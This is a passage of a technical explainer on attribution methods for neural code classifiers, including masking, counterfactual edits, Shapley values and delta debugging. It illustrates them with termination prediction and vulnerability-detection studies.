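Pham and colleagues found this in text classifiers. The language model BERT could predict each word of "hot air balloons" from its context with a probability above 0.96, and all three words received attribution scores near zero. The researchers then randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer three times, and the scores stayed near zero each time. Across three datasets, BERT guessed the hidden word correctly 49% to 65% of the time. The problem may well be worse in code, because much of it follows fixed patterns. For example, the condition `i < n` is easy to predict after `for (int i = 0;`.

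Earlier work had reported that input marginalization beat simpler placeholders, but its test also used BERT to replace words. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, marginalization came last. They also retrained the classifier on data without the highest-scoring words, which should lower accuracy most when the scores identify the words that matter. Removing 10% of the words reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with scores from plain deletion and to 76.2% with scores from marginalization. With 20% or 30% removed, the difference was not statistically significant. In the same retraining test, fill-ins did help a method that removes about half the words at once, where plain deletion leaves very little readable text.

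In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) examined how much hate-speech classifiers rely on words such as "women" and "Muslims" when they correctly flag a hateful sentence. Their generator fills each gap with a phrase of one to seven tokens. They trained it only on harmless text, so a replacement is unlikely to preserve the prediction by being hateful itself. A similar generator for loop guards could learn from terminating programs only.

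They measured a word's necessity, which is roughly how often the prediction changes when the generator replaces the word, sometimes along with others. Then they repeated the experiment with BERT's mask token in the same positions. Masking gave a lower necessity in all 12 combinations of the six classifiers and two groups of people. For "women", necessity fell from 0.82 to 0.53 in one classifier and from 0.54 to 0.19 in another. This may be because "I hate" followed by a blank still resembles hate speech, whereas one of the generated sentences, "I hate surprises", clearly isn't.

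The order of the classifiers hardly changed. For "women" it stayed the same apart from ties, and for "Muslims" only two classifiers with almost equal scores, 0.83 and 0.82, switched places. For code, this suggests comparing guards only when each was replaced with the same placeholder, and giving little weight to the size of a single score. Balkır and colleagues suggest using masks when speed matters, or as a first pass to choose which words to study more closely. Generated replacements take longer, but a person can read them and judge whether they make sense.

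### Edits that change the prediction

Cito and colleagues search for a small edit that changes the predicted label, rather than averaging over replacements. They call such an edit a counterfactual explanation and require that it change the predicted label, change the correct label, and leave the program looking like the code the classifier was trained on. The second requirement distinguishes an explanation from an adversarial example, which is an edit that fools a classifier without changing the correct label.

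The search first hides one token and uses a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens, to generate plausible replacements. It runs the classifier with each replacement and keeps those that change the label. If none do, the search takes the most promising set of tokens so far and adds another token to it. When a name occurs several times, the search changes every occurrence, because engineers told the researchers that partial renaming made no sense.

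In the running example, the search might hide the 0 on line 2 and try 1 in its place. The new program always stops, so if the label changed to "terminating", the edit would both explain the prediction and fix the bug. If renaming `step` to `count` changed the label instead, the program would still run forever on positive numbers, so the classifier would be wrong about one of the two versions. The search can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't have the correct labels, so it relies on the classifier being accurate. A person can often notice when an edit shouldn't have mattered.

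Cito and colleagues tried this on classifiers that reviewed code changes at Facebook. In one example, a classifier predicts that a change will slow the software down, and replacing a call to `genHandle` with `genSimple` reverses the prediction. A developer then knows to look at that call first. Three engineers and researchers at the company examined 30 predictions with their explanations. They found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26 cases. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the edits improved their judgment. Even strange edits were useful, because participants took them as a sign that the prediction was probably wrong.

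The researchers also compared replacement with a method that deletes tokens until the label changes. They counted an explanation as matching an expert's reasons if at least half of the tokens overlapped, and preferred the shorter explanation when both methods matched. Replacement won or tied in 10 of 11 cases and deletion in 2. The comparison is biased toward replacement, because the researchers started with 30 code changes and kept only those for which their own method had found an explanation of at most five tokens. Deletion found no explanation in four of the 11 cases, but it wasn't tested on the excluded changes, where it might have done better or worse.

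### Finding the cause of non-termination

Masking suits termination prediction because whether a loop ends depends on its guard and on what the body does to the guard's variables. In the graph network that Alon and David built in 2022, the attention weights highlighted every loop's guard, not just the faulty one. Masking one guard at a time would test more directly whether the prediction depended on a particular loop, but Alon and David did not try this.

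Alon and David trained a second network to label each node of the syntax tree as a cause of non-termination or not. This is semantic segmentation, a technique from image recognition in which a network classifies each pixel as, say, part of a cat or not. Training the network requires programs with the cause already marked, so they generated small programs with two to five loops and ran each one on many inputs. If a run exceeded a time limit, they marked the head of the outermost loop that seemed to run forever. They chose the outermost one because an infinite outer loop also makes the program revisit its inner loops forever.

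These labels simplify the problem. A slow program can exceed the time limit and still finish, and testing can miss the one input that makes a program run forever. If a program has several infinite loops, only the first one found gets a mark. In the running example, the mark would go on line 3, so a network trained this way learns not to mark line 2, where the faulty 0 is.

On 50 test programs in C, the network's Dice coefficient was 0.947. This measures the overlap between the marked and the correct nodes, and a perfect match scores 1. For Python it was 0.876. The exact values need some caution because the paper reports an intersection over union of 0.856 and a Dice coefficient of 0.843 for a simpler version of the network on Python. Under the standard definitions, intersection over union cannot exceed the Dice coefficient.

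To recover the other lines involved, Alon and David suggest taking a program slice. A slice of the running example based on the variables in the guard would keep lines 1 to 5 and drop only the print statement. In their own example, slicing reduced a program from three loops to one. An automatic testing tool then took 6 seconds to find an input that made the program run past a five-second limit, compared with 12 seconds for the full program.

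The second network makes its own prediction about the cause and doesn't explain the first network's prediction. If the termination classifier relied on a misleading variable name, the segmentation network would still mark a loop. In *Transformers for Program Termination*, Alon and David (2026) also explain the termination estimate itself. They combine several small transformer encoders, trained in different ways to cope with the scarcity of non-terminating examples. The combination outperformed each single transformer, general-purpose language models and graph-based methods. An attribution pipeline then produces explanations that take the program's syntax into account.

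Researchers can also ask a language model to state the condition under which a program runs forever. Sultan and colleagues tested this on 40 short programs with at most two input variables, for which people had written down the exact condition. For the running example, the answer is `x > 0`. The condition `x > 10` is sound, meaning that every input it covers makes the program run forever, but incomplete because it leaves out 1 to 10. The condition `x >= 0` is complete but unsound, because the program stops when the user types 0.

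The researchers used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check whether each answer was logically equivalent to the human one. For whole numbers, `x >= 1` therefore counts as correct even if the human wrote the condition differently, while an answer that covers only some of the endless runs counts as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, was right 87% of the time on a single attempt, and 77% of the time on 40 harder programs whose conditions involve products or squares of variables. It typically erred by leaving out a check that comes before the loop or by giving a condition that was sound but incomplete.

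Unlike a masking score, such a condition is a claim about the program that can be false. An input of 0 refutes `x >= 0`, because the program stops. The hand trace with an input of 5 refutes `x > 10` as a complete answer, because the program never stops on that input and the condition leaves it out. The masking score of 0.22 describes how the classifier's output responds to a change in the text, but it doesn't show which inputs make the program run forever. Even a correct condition doesn't show how the output responds to the text, since a model can state the right condition after reaching its label in some other way.

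## Shapley values with lines instead of tokens

Removing the guard and the loop from line 3 in different orders gave the guard either 0.22 or 0.12 of the same total drop of 0.74. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives the guard 0.17 and the presence of a loop 0.57. Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it as the basis for SHAP, a widely used attribution method, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For whole lines, the average covers every possible order of adding the lines back to an empty file. Each line returns to its original position, so the order affects only when a line appears.

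### Players, coalitions and the formula

In game theory terms, the players are the parts that share the credit, here the n lines of a program. A coalition is any set S of players, and the value function v(S) is again the output with only those lines present. The formula assumes that the empty coalition is worth 0, so we first subtract the output for an empty file from every value. In the running example, the output for the empty file is 0.10, as before, so the six lines together are worth 0.82.

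When line i joins a coalition S, its marginal contribution is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of line i is a weighted sum of these contributions over every coalition that lacks the line:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of lines in S, and n! is the number of ways to order n lines. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the lines in S come before line i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the lines before it and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the lines after it.

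Leave-one-line-out attribution computes only the term of this sum in which S contains every line except i. The marginal contribution in that term is line i's deletion score, and its weight is (n − 1)! · 0! / n! = 1/n. In the six-line program, line 3's deletion score of 0.74 adds 0.74 / 6 = 0.12 to its Shapley value. The rest of that value comes from the 31 coalitions that lack at least one line besides line 3. In a 35-line method, the deletion score has less than 3% of the weight.

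### The four axioms

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state for attribution. In terms of lines, they are:

- Efficiency: the scores of all the lines add up to the value of the whole program.
- Symmetry: two lines that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a line that never changes the output, whatever other lines are present, gets 0.
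- Additivity: if a system outputs a weighted sum of two classifiers' outputs, a line's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for the two classifiers.

The proof of uniqueness starts with simple games whose value is 1 when every line in a set T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives a score of 0 to every line outside T. Symmetry and efficiency then require the lines in T to share the 1 equally. Every value function is a weighted sum of these games, so additivity determines its scores.

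Leave-one-line-out satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity, but not efficiency. It uses the same marginal contribution as the Shapley value, but its scores aren't guaranteed to add up to the right total, which is why the six deletion scores came to 1.17 instead of 0.82. Rescaling them doesn't always fix this, because sometimes every deletion score is 0.

### Redundant lines and lines that need each other

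The C function `strcpy` copies text into a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory, without checking that the text fits. Suppose a program calls it on lines A and B, and either call is enough to raise a detector's probability of "vulnerable" by 0.8. Deleting one line leaves the other in place, so the probability doesn't change and both leave-one-line-out scores are 0. The Shapley value averages each line's contribution over the two orders in which the lines can be added. Whichever call comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each line scores 0.4.

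In another program, line A declares a small buffer and line B copies text into it. The output rises by 0.8 only when both lines are present. Deleting either line removes the whole effect, so each gets a leave-one-line-out score of 0.8, and the scores sum to twice the total effect. Whichever line is added second contributes the full 0.8, so averaging over the two orders again gives each line a Shapley value of 0.4.

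The Shapley values add up correctly in both programs, but they are identical even though clearing the alarm takes two deletions in the program with redundant calls and only one in the program with the buffer. The deletion scores show this difference, so it is worth computing them alongside the Shapley values. In these two-line cases, a deletion score of 0 with a Shapley value of 0.4 means that either line is enough to trigger the alarm, while a deletion score of 0.8 with the same Shapley value means that both lines are needed.

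Redundancy and joint need can also occur together. Suppose a program sets `step` to 0 twice, on lines A and B, before a loop L that subtracts it. The probability of "non-terminating" rises by 0.8 if the loop and at least one assignment are present. The table shows how much each line adds in each of the six orders.

| Order of adding | L | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, A, B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| L, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
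| A, L, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, L | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, L, A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, L | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Leave-one-line-out | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The deletion scores happen to add up to the right total here, but they give the assignments no credit. The Shapley values still rank the loop first and show that the assignments contribute.

The Shapley values aren't obviously the better explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a case with the same structure, in which beetles grow long wings at a certain temperature if they carry either of two mutations. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, people prefer to cite the temperature, since long wings require it but can develop with either mutation. The deletion scores of 0.8, 0 and 0 match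 that preference, but the Shapley values would be more useful to a programmer who needs to find every bad assignment.

### Adding up tokens or scoring lines directly

Many tools treat each token as a player. One way to get line scores is to compute a Shapley value for every token and add up the values within each line. Another is to make each line a single player, so that its tokens are always present or absent together. The line scores add up to the same total under both methods, but the scores of individual lines often differ.

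Suppose line A is `strcpy(buf, input);` and line B is `char buf[8];`. A detector's output rises by 1 only if it receives the tokens `strcpy` and `input` from line A and the token `8` from line B. All three tokens are necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. These values sum to 2/3 for line A and 1/3 for line B. If the players are lines instead, both are necessary, so each gets 1/2.

The sum of a line's token values depends on how many of its tokens the label needs. If the label needs k tokens from line A and one from line B, line A gets k/(k + 1). A tokenizer that splits `strcpy` in two would raise line A's share from 2/3 to 3/4 without any change to the code. When the lines are redundant, extra tokens lower line A's share instead. If the k tokens of line A are together enough for the label, and the one token of line B is enough by itself, line A gets credit only in orders where B's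 token comes last, so its share is 1/(k + 1). With lines as players, each line gets 1/2 in both cases.

The two methods agree whenever the lines do not interact with each other, even if the tokens inside a line do. Lines of code usually do interact, since most use something that another line defines. Only the version with lines as players includes the leave-one-line-out score as one of its terms, so it is the natural choice for comparing Shapley values with leave-one-line-out scores.

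It does not remove every arbitrary choice, however, because the theory doesn't determine what should count as a player. If a programmer spreads the `strcpy` call over two physical lines and the detector needs both, the call gets 2/3 again. Duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppose a program has three unsafe calls, two of them identical, and any one is enough for the label. Treating the identical calls as one player gives the remaining call 1/2, while treating them as two gives it 1/3. Kumar and colleagues derive the same shift for a table in which one column duplicates another.

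### Estimating the values with fewer runs

A 30-line program has 2^30 coalitions, or about 1.07 billion. Running the classifier on all of them would take 12 days at a thousand runs per second, whereas leave-one-line-out takes 31 runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 players, so Shapley values for most functions have to be estimated.

Permutation sampling adds lines to an empty file one at a time in random order and records how much each line changes the output. It repeats this for many orders and averages each line's changes. For a 30-line program, each order takes 29 runs, plus two runs shared by all orders for the empty file and the whole program, so 100 orders take 2,902 runs. The changes within each order add up to the total change from the empty file to the whole program, so the averages do too.

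The estimate is correct on average, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the three-line game above, line A adds 0.8 in one order out of six and nothing in the others, so its contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.30. With 100 random orders, the standard error is 0.03, against a true value of 0.133. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. Sampling can therefore find the most important lines fairly quickly, but it needs far more runs to rank lines with similar values.

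KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It runs the classifier on a sample of coalitions and fits a simple formula to the outputs, with a constant plus one coefficient for each line that is present. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression includes every coalition and gives one with k of the n lines the weight

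(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the complete program the weight is infinite, so the formula must match those two outputs exactly.

The three-line game is small enough to check by hand. Every coalition of one or two lines has weight 1/3, so the regression minimizes the unweighted sum of squared errors. Let x be the coefficient of the loop. The coefficients must add up to 0.8, and A and B are interchangeable, so A and B each get (0.8 − x)/2. The six squared errors add up to x² + 2(0.8 − x)², which is smallest at x = 0.533, the value in the table.

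With 30 lines, a coalition missing one line has a weight of 1/30, while one with half the lines has a weight of less than a billionth. The coalitions from leave-one-line-out are therefore among those that affect the regression most. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs than direct sampling for similar accuracy, because each run helps estimate all the coefficients. Both methods still run the classifier on half-empty programs unlike anything in its training data.

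### FeatureSHAP

Another way to reduce the computation is to use fewer, larger players. In December 2025 Vitale and colleagues introduced FeatureSHAP, a tool that explains language models that write or summarize code. It divides the input into units called features. For source code, a parser makes the method's declaration and each top-level statement separate features, so a loop and its body form a single player. For a written programming request, a language model splits the text into parts such as the summary and the individual requirements. Grouping 200 tokens into 8 features reduces the number of coalitions from 2^200 to 256.

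FeatureSHAP deletes features, reruns the model and measures how similar the new output is to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses this similarity as its value function because a model that writes text has no single label whose probability it could use instead. The final scores add up to 1.

Vitale and colleagues tested the tool by inserting an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and measuring how much credit it received. When the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code, the sentence received an average score of 0.011, compared with 0.168 when the scores were random. Across four models and two tasks, the average ranged from 0.010 to 0.049, and the median was always 0.

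In a harder test, the researchers inserted part of another prompt or program from the same dataset. This time they also asked GPT-5-mini to estimate the scores directly from the input and output. On average, FeatureSHAP gave the inserted part less credit in five of the eight comparisons, and GPT-5-mini gave it less in the other three. The averages were all small, at 0.035 or less.

These tests can't show that Shapley values are better than leave-one-out. To ensure that the inserted text was irrelevant, they included only cases in which the output stayed exactly the same. Deleting the text again therefore changes nothing, so leave-one-out would give it a perfect score of 0. Exact Shapley values could do worse. For example, inserting a second `strcpy` call into a program that already has one might leave the output unchanged, and the call's Shapley value of 0.4 would then count as an error.

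The experiments may also not have computed full Shapley values. Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to 0, which they describe as using only the essential combinations of features. In TokenSHAP, the token-based method that FeatureSHAP extends, each essential combination leaves out a single token. If FeatureSHAP follows the same rule, its reported scores come from leave-one-out runs.

The journal version, from August 2026, adds a comparison with TokenSHAP, whose token scores it sums within each feature. FeatureSHAP was better at giving irrelevant text little credit, and it produced explanations within a few seconds at a substantially lower cost. These results support using players larger than single tokens, whether or not the scores are true Shapley values.

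The researchers also showed six explanations to 37 people from their own academic network. Nearly half were PhD students, and about a fifth worked in industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one code-generation example got a median of 3 for faithfulness. To rate faithfulness, participants judged whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the ones that mattered most to the output. They could only do this by reading the input and output themselves, so the ratings show that the explanations were convincing, not that they were accurate. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

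### Scoring pieces alone or in combination

A line can also be scored by adding it to an empty program instead of deleting it from the complete one. This is the term of the Shapley sum in which S is empty, and like the deletion term, it has weight 1/n. Scoring by addition makes the opposite mistakes from scoring by deletion. The two redundant `strcpy` calls would score 0.8 each, while the buffer declaration and the copy that needs it would both score 0. With only two lines, the Shapley value is the average of the addition and deletion scores.

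Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *REPOSHAPLEY*, compared scores of this kind with a method meant to account for combinations. In their task, code completion, a model fills in missing code using ten chunks retrieved from other files in the project. Some chunks, such as an interface and its implementation, help only in combination, and others mislead the model. The researchers train the model to decide which chunks to keep, using examples labeled in advance.

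A small model completed 61.3% of missing lines exactly when the labels came from the full method, compared with 58.5% when they came from scoring each chunk alone. For calls to the project's own functions, the figures were 53.6% and 48.5%.

This is weaker evidence for Shapley values than it seems. Running the model on all 1,024 combinations of ten chunks required too much computation, so Huo and colleagues replaced the value function with a formula that sums the individual scores of the chunks in a coalition and applies a sigmoid to the sum. Because the sigmoid is always increasing, a chunk with a higher individual score adds more to every coalition. The Shapley values therefore have the same signs as the individual scores and rank the chunks in the same order.

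The new information comes from the next step. The model completes the code with several promising sets of chunks, and the method keeps the set that works best. Without this step, the share of exact completions fell to 38.5%. A version without the sigmoid, which should propose the same sets, reached 59.9%, so some of the smaller differences may be random variation between training runs. The experiment supports testing combinations on the real model, but not the Shapley formula itself. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can miss chunks that are weak alone but useful together, like the buffer and the copy.

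### Do the axioms make a good explanation?

Kumar and colleagues argue that the axioms guarantee a fair division but not a useful explanation. They question additivity in particular, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning for someone studying one classifier. Without additivity, other formulas become possible, such as one that gives 0 to lines that never matter and splits the total equally among the rest. In the loop example, this formula would give all three lines 0.267, so the loop's higher score depends on additivity.

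Additivity does have a clear meaning for a detector that averages the outputs of several networks, since a line's score is the average of its scores for each network. Lundberg and Lee also derive the Shapley formula using consistency instead of additivity. Consistency requires that a line's score not fall if its contribution to every coalition stays the same or grows when the model changes. Equal splitting breaks this rule. Suppose line B always adds 0.8 and line A adds nothing, so B gets 0.8. If the model changes so that A always adds 0.01, equal splitting gives each line 0.405. B's score has nearly halved, though its effect hasn't changed. Anyone who rejects the Shapley value because of additivity must also give up consistency or efficiency.

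A second objection defines relevance differently. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to some irreducible explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but no longer does if any one of them is removed. It shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 and an irrelevant feature a nonzero one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones. The dummy axiom still holds in these cases, so an irrelevant feature with a nonzero Shapley value must change the value of at least one coalition. The disagreement is about whether this change should count when the feature isn't needed to guarantee the prediction.

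Scores can also vary between models that are equally good. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Lines that open and close a file, for example, usually appear together, so two detectors trained on the same data may rely on different ones. Averaging the scores over many models makes the ranking more stable but gives up completeness within each group of correlated features. The variation isn't an error if the aim is to explain one detector, but it matters more to a programmer who takes the top line as the location of the bug, because retraining the detector could put a different line at the top.

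*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises the most general objection. It applies to every method, including SHAP, that is both complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline) and linear (a weaker relative of additivity). The paper proves that, for any score such a method might give a feature, a sufficiently flexible model could have that score whether its output rises or falls as the feature increases. A rule that predicts the direction from the score alone therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing.

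This is a worst-case result, and trained models might behave better than the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several tabular and image datasets. SHAP performed about as well as guessing at determining which way to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, including gradients, sometimes did better on tables, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing. The experiments did not include code.

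The theorem also assumes features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a line has only two, present or absent. Even so, the two-line programs above show the same problem, since Shapley values alone can't distinguish them. Each line has a Shapley value of 0.4 in both programs, but deleting one line leaves the output unchanged in one program and lowers it by 0.8 in the other.

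Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Leave-one-line-out directly tests how the prediction changes when a programmer deletes one line, and for that question it doesn't matter that the scores don't add up as Shapley values do. To test whether two `strcpy` calls together account for the alarm, one can delete both and run the classifier again.

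## Necessary lines, sufficient lines and minimal programs

Deleting both `strcpy` calls shows whether the alarm survives without them. It doesn't show whether the two calls would trigger the alarm by themselves, or whether an even smaller piece of the program would. Each of these tests corresponds to a different property:

- A set of lines is necessary if deleting it from the whole program changes the predicted label.
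- A set of lines is sufficient if the classifier predicts the same label from those lines alone.
- A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

Leave-one-line-out attribution tests only whether individual lines are necessary. With a threshold of 0.5, line 3 is the only necessary line in the running example, but that doesn't make it sufficient. Suppose the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.40 when it sees only line 3, 0.12 when it sees only line 2, and 0.80 when it sees both. Lines 2 and 3 then form a minimal program, because together they are enough to keep the label and neither is enough alone.

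Line 2 belongs to this minimal program even though it isn't necessary in the whole program. There must also be a minimal program without line 2, because the other five lines are sufficient and we can shrink them until no smaller part keeps the label. Redundant lines are the extreme case, since either of the two `strcpy` calls is sufficient and neither is necessary.

### What matters to the classifier and what matters to the program

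All three properties describe the classifier and needn't match what causes the program's behaviour, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. A perfect classifier might output 1 for every program that can run forever and 0 for every other program. Deleting line 4, `x = x - step;`, leaves an empty loop that still never ends, so the output stays at 1 and the line scores 0. Line 4 is part of the fault, but it gets the same score as line 6, the print statement, which has nothing to do with the fault.

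Line 4 is at fault because it fails to lower `x`, and deleting it doesn't lower `x` either. Changing it to `x = x - 1;` would lower `x`, and the perfect classifier's output would then drop from 1 to 0. The edits that Cito and colleagues search for can reveal this kind of dependence, but deletion can't. Deletion also fails when the flaw is an omission, such as a function never checking that a pointer is valid, because there is nothing to delete.

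Conversely, a comment such as "fix this later" can be necessary for a detector's label without affecting what the program does. Its high score is then useless for fault localisation, which means finding the lines that contain the bug, regardless of which lines the classifier used. One way to measure this mismatch is to shrink a program to what the classifier needs and check whether the bug is still there.

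### Delta debugging

Delta debugging, the usual tool for shrinking programs, comes from software testing. In July 1999 the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports and asked volunteers to cut each one down to the part that caused the failure. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) automated this work in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*. Their algorithm reduced one web page that crashed the browser from 896 lines to one, and a sequence of 95 user actions to three.

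To apply the algorithm to a classifier, one replaces the test "does the browser still crash?" with "does the classifier still predict the same label?" The steps are:

1. Split the program into two pieces of about equal size.
2. Run the classifier on each piece alone. If a piece keeps the label, discard everything else and return to step 1 with that piece.
3. Otherwise, run the classifier on the program without each piece in turn. If the label survives, discard the missing piece and return to step 2 with the others.
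4. If nothing has worked, split the program into twice as many pieces, up to one per line, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when every piece is a single line and the label doesn't survive without any of them.

Hildebrandt and Zeller give an example with eight parts, where the failure occurs only if parts 1, 7 and 8 are all present. The table shows the same search for an eight-line program that keeps its label only if lines 1, 7 and 8 all remain.

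| Lines left | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1–4, 5–8 | Neither half keeps the label |
| 1 to 8 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | The label survives without 3–4 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1–2, 5–6, 7–8 | The label survives without 5–6 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1–2, 7–8 | Neither pair keeps the label |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Single lines | The label survives without 2 |
| 1, 7, 8 | Single lines | The label needs every line |

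Hildebrandt and Zeller count 19 tests for this, while trying every smaller version would take 254. The result is a 1-minimal program, which keeps the prediction but would lose it if any single remaining part were removed. The algorithm guarantees this because it stops only after trying each of those removals.

A 1-minimal program isn't always the smallest one, because removing two parts together may work where removing either one fails. Suppose a tool accepts only code that compiles, and the program contains an irrelevant `if (debug) {` with its closing brace. Deleting only one of those lines stops the program from compiling, so both may remain, although deleting both would be harmless. Ruling out every such case requires testing every subset, which is impractical for a 35-line method. Delta debugging needs at most 35² + 3 × 35 = 1,330 runs for a method of that length, and only about 10 if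 a single line triggers the label in every version that contains it.

A program can also have several 1-minimal versions. Suppose the running example keeps its label only if line 3 remains along with line 2 or line 4. Delta debugging starts by testing the first half, lines 1 to 3. That half keeps the label, so delta debugging discards line 4 and ends with lines 2 and 3. Lines 3 and 4 would have been an equally small answer, so the absence of line 4 from the result doesn't show that it has no effect on the label.

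The journal version, *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002), also describes how to isolate the difference between an input that fails and one that doesn't. For a classifier, this would mean finding two similar programs with different labels.

### How little code the models needed

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied delta debugging to four neural networks, small by today's standards. Two, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, predicted the name of a Java method from its body. The other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, checked Python functions for uses of the wrong variable. The researchers reduced 1,000 correctly named methods and 2,000 correctly classified functions, usually one token at a time.

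The models could make the same predictions from much less code. On average, the algorithm removed 62% of the tokens it was allowed to remove for Code2Vec and 61% for Code2Seq on the method-naming task, and 94% for the recurrent network and 89% for the transformer on the variable task. The percentages aren't directly comparable across tasks, because the method-naming models required code that still parsed, while the variable models required every variable to stay in place as a possible answer.

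In one example, Code2Vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. Removing one character at a time reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, and Code2Vec still predicted the right name with a probability of 0.79. The call to `onCreate` was enough, without any clue specific to Android or the keyword `super`, which would tell a programmer that the method extends another with the same name. During the reduction, the probability fell from 1.0 to 0.46 and then rose to 0.86, so removing code doesn't always weaken a prediction.

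The unit of removal affects the result too. For a method that Code2Vec correctly named `main`, removing whole nodes of the syntax tree left only the signature, with its argument `args`, while removing single characters left a fragment that contained a call to `Main`. Both fragments were sufficient for the prediction, but they suggest different explanations. The reductions were about as large for wrong predictions (65%) as for right ones (63%), so a short fragment isn't a sign that the prediction is correct.

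These experiments show that most of the code was unnecessary for keeping the label, but it may still have affected the output. In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) recorded the probabilities while reducing 1,000 programs for each of seven models, and looked for steps that changed the probability by at least 0.1 without changing the label. They found such steps in 46% and 55% of programs for two vulnerability detectors, and in about 95% for the two variable-misuse models. Removing the tokens `throw` and `new` from one method lowered the probability from 0.86 to 0.75. Delta debugging discards these tokens as unneeded, while a deletion score would record the drop.

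### Checking whether the bug survives

A small sufficient program can show whether a detector's prediction depends on the bug it has supposedly found. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, tested this on detectors of vulnerable C functions. They used delta debugging to shrink each function that a detector had correctly flagged, keeping only versions that compiled, were still flagged and had no new bugs introduced by the cuts. Then they used Infer, a tool that finds bugs without running the code, to check whether the original bug was still present. When Infer's result didn't match the known bug, they checked instead whether the reduced code still contained the buggy lines.

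In one example, a function copied 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10, and a convolutional network correctly flagged it. The network also flagged the reduced version, which contained an empty loop and no copying, and so could not overflow the buffer.

Suneja and colleagues summarize such results with signal-aware recall. Ordinary recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags:

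recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of vulnerable functions it flags and FN is the number it misses. Signal-aware recall counts a flagged function only if its reduced version still contains the original bug. If TP′ is the number of such functions, then

signal-aware recall = TP′ / (TP + FN)

For example, if a detector flags 95 of 100 vulnerable functions and 58 of the reduced versions still contain the bug, its recall is 95% and its signal-aware recall is 58%.

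The study tested a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a graph network on three datasets. S-bAbI and Juliet contain artificial programs, and the third dataset contains GitHub functions from five open-source projects, including OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The table gives recall followed by signal-aware recall, in percent.

| Dataset | Convolutional | Recurrent | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
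| Juliet | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
| GitHub | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

On s-bAbI, recall fell from the high 90s to below 60 for two of the three networks. The drop was smaller on Juliet, and smaller still on the GitHub functions, where recall started much lower. On both artificial datasets, the three networks flagged nearly the same functions, and the bug survived reduction in nearly the same ones. Since the networks work very differently, this overlap suggests they learned the same quirks of the data.

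More than 85% of the flagged functions could shrink without losing the label, and the average reduction was between 39% and 46%. Of the 534 functions that stayed whole for the convolutional network on Juliet, 476 used Windows headers that the researchers' Linux machines couldn't compile, so the detector may not have needed those functions in full. An unreduced function still contains its bug, so such cases probably raised the signal-aware recall.

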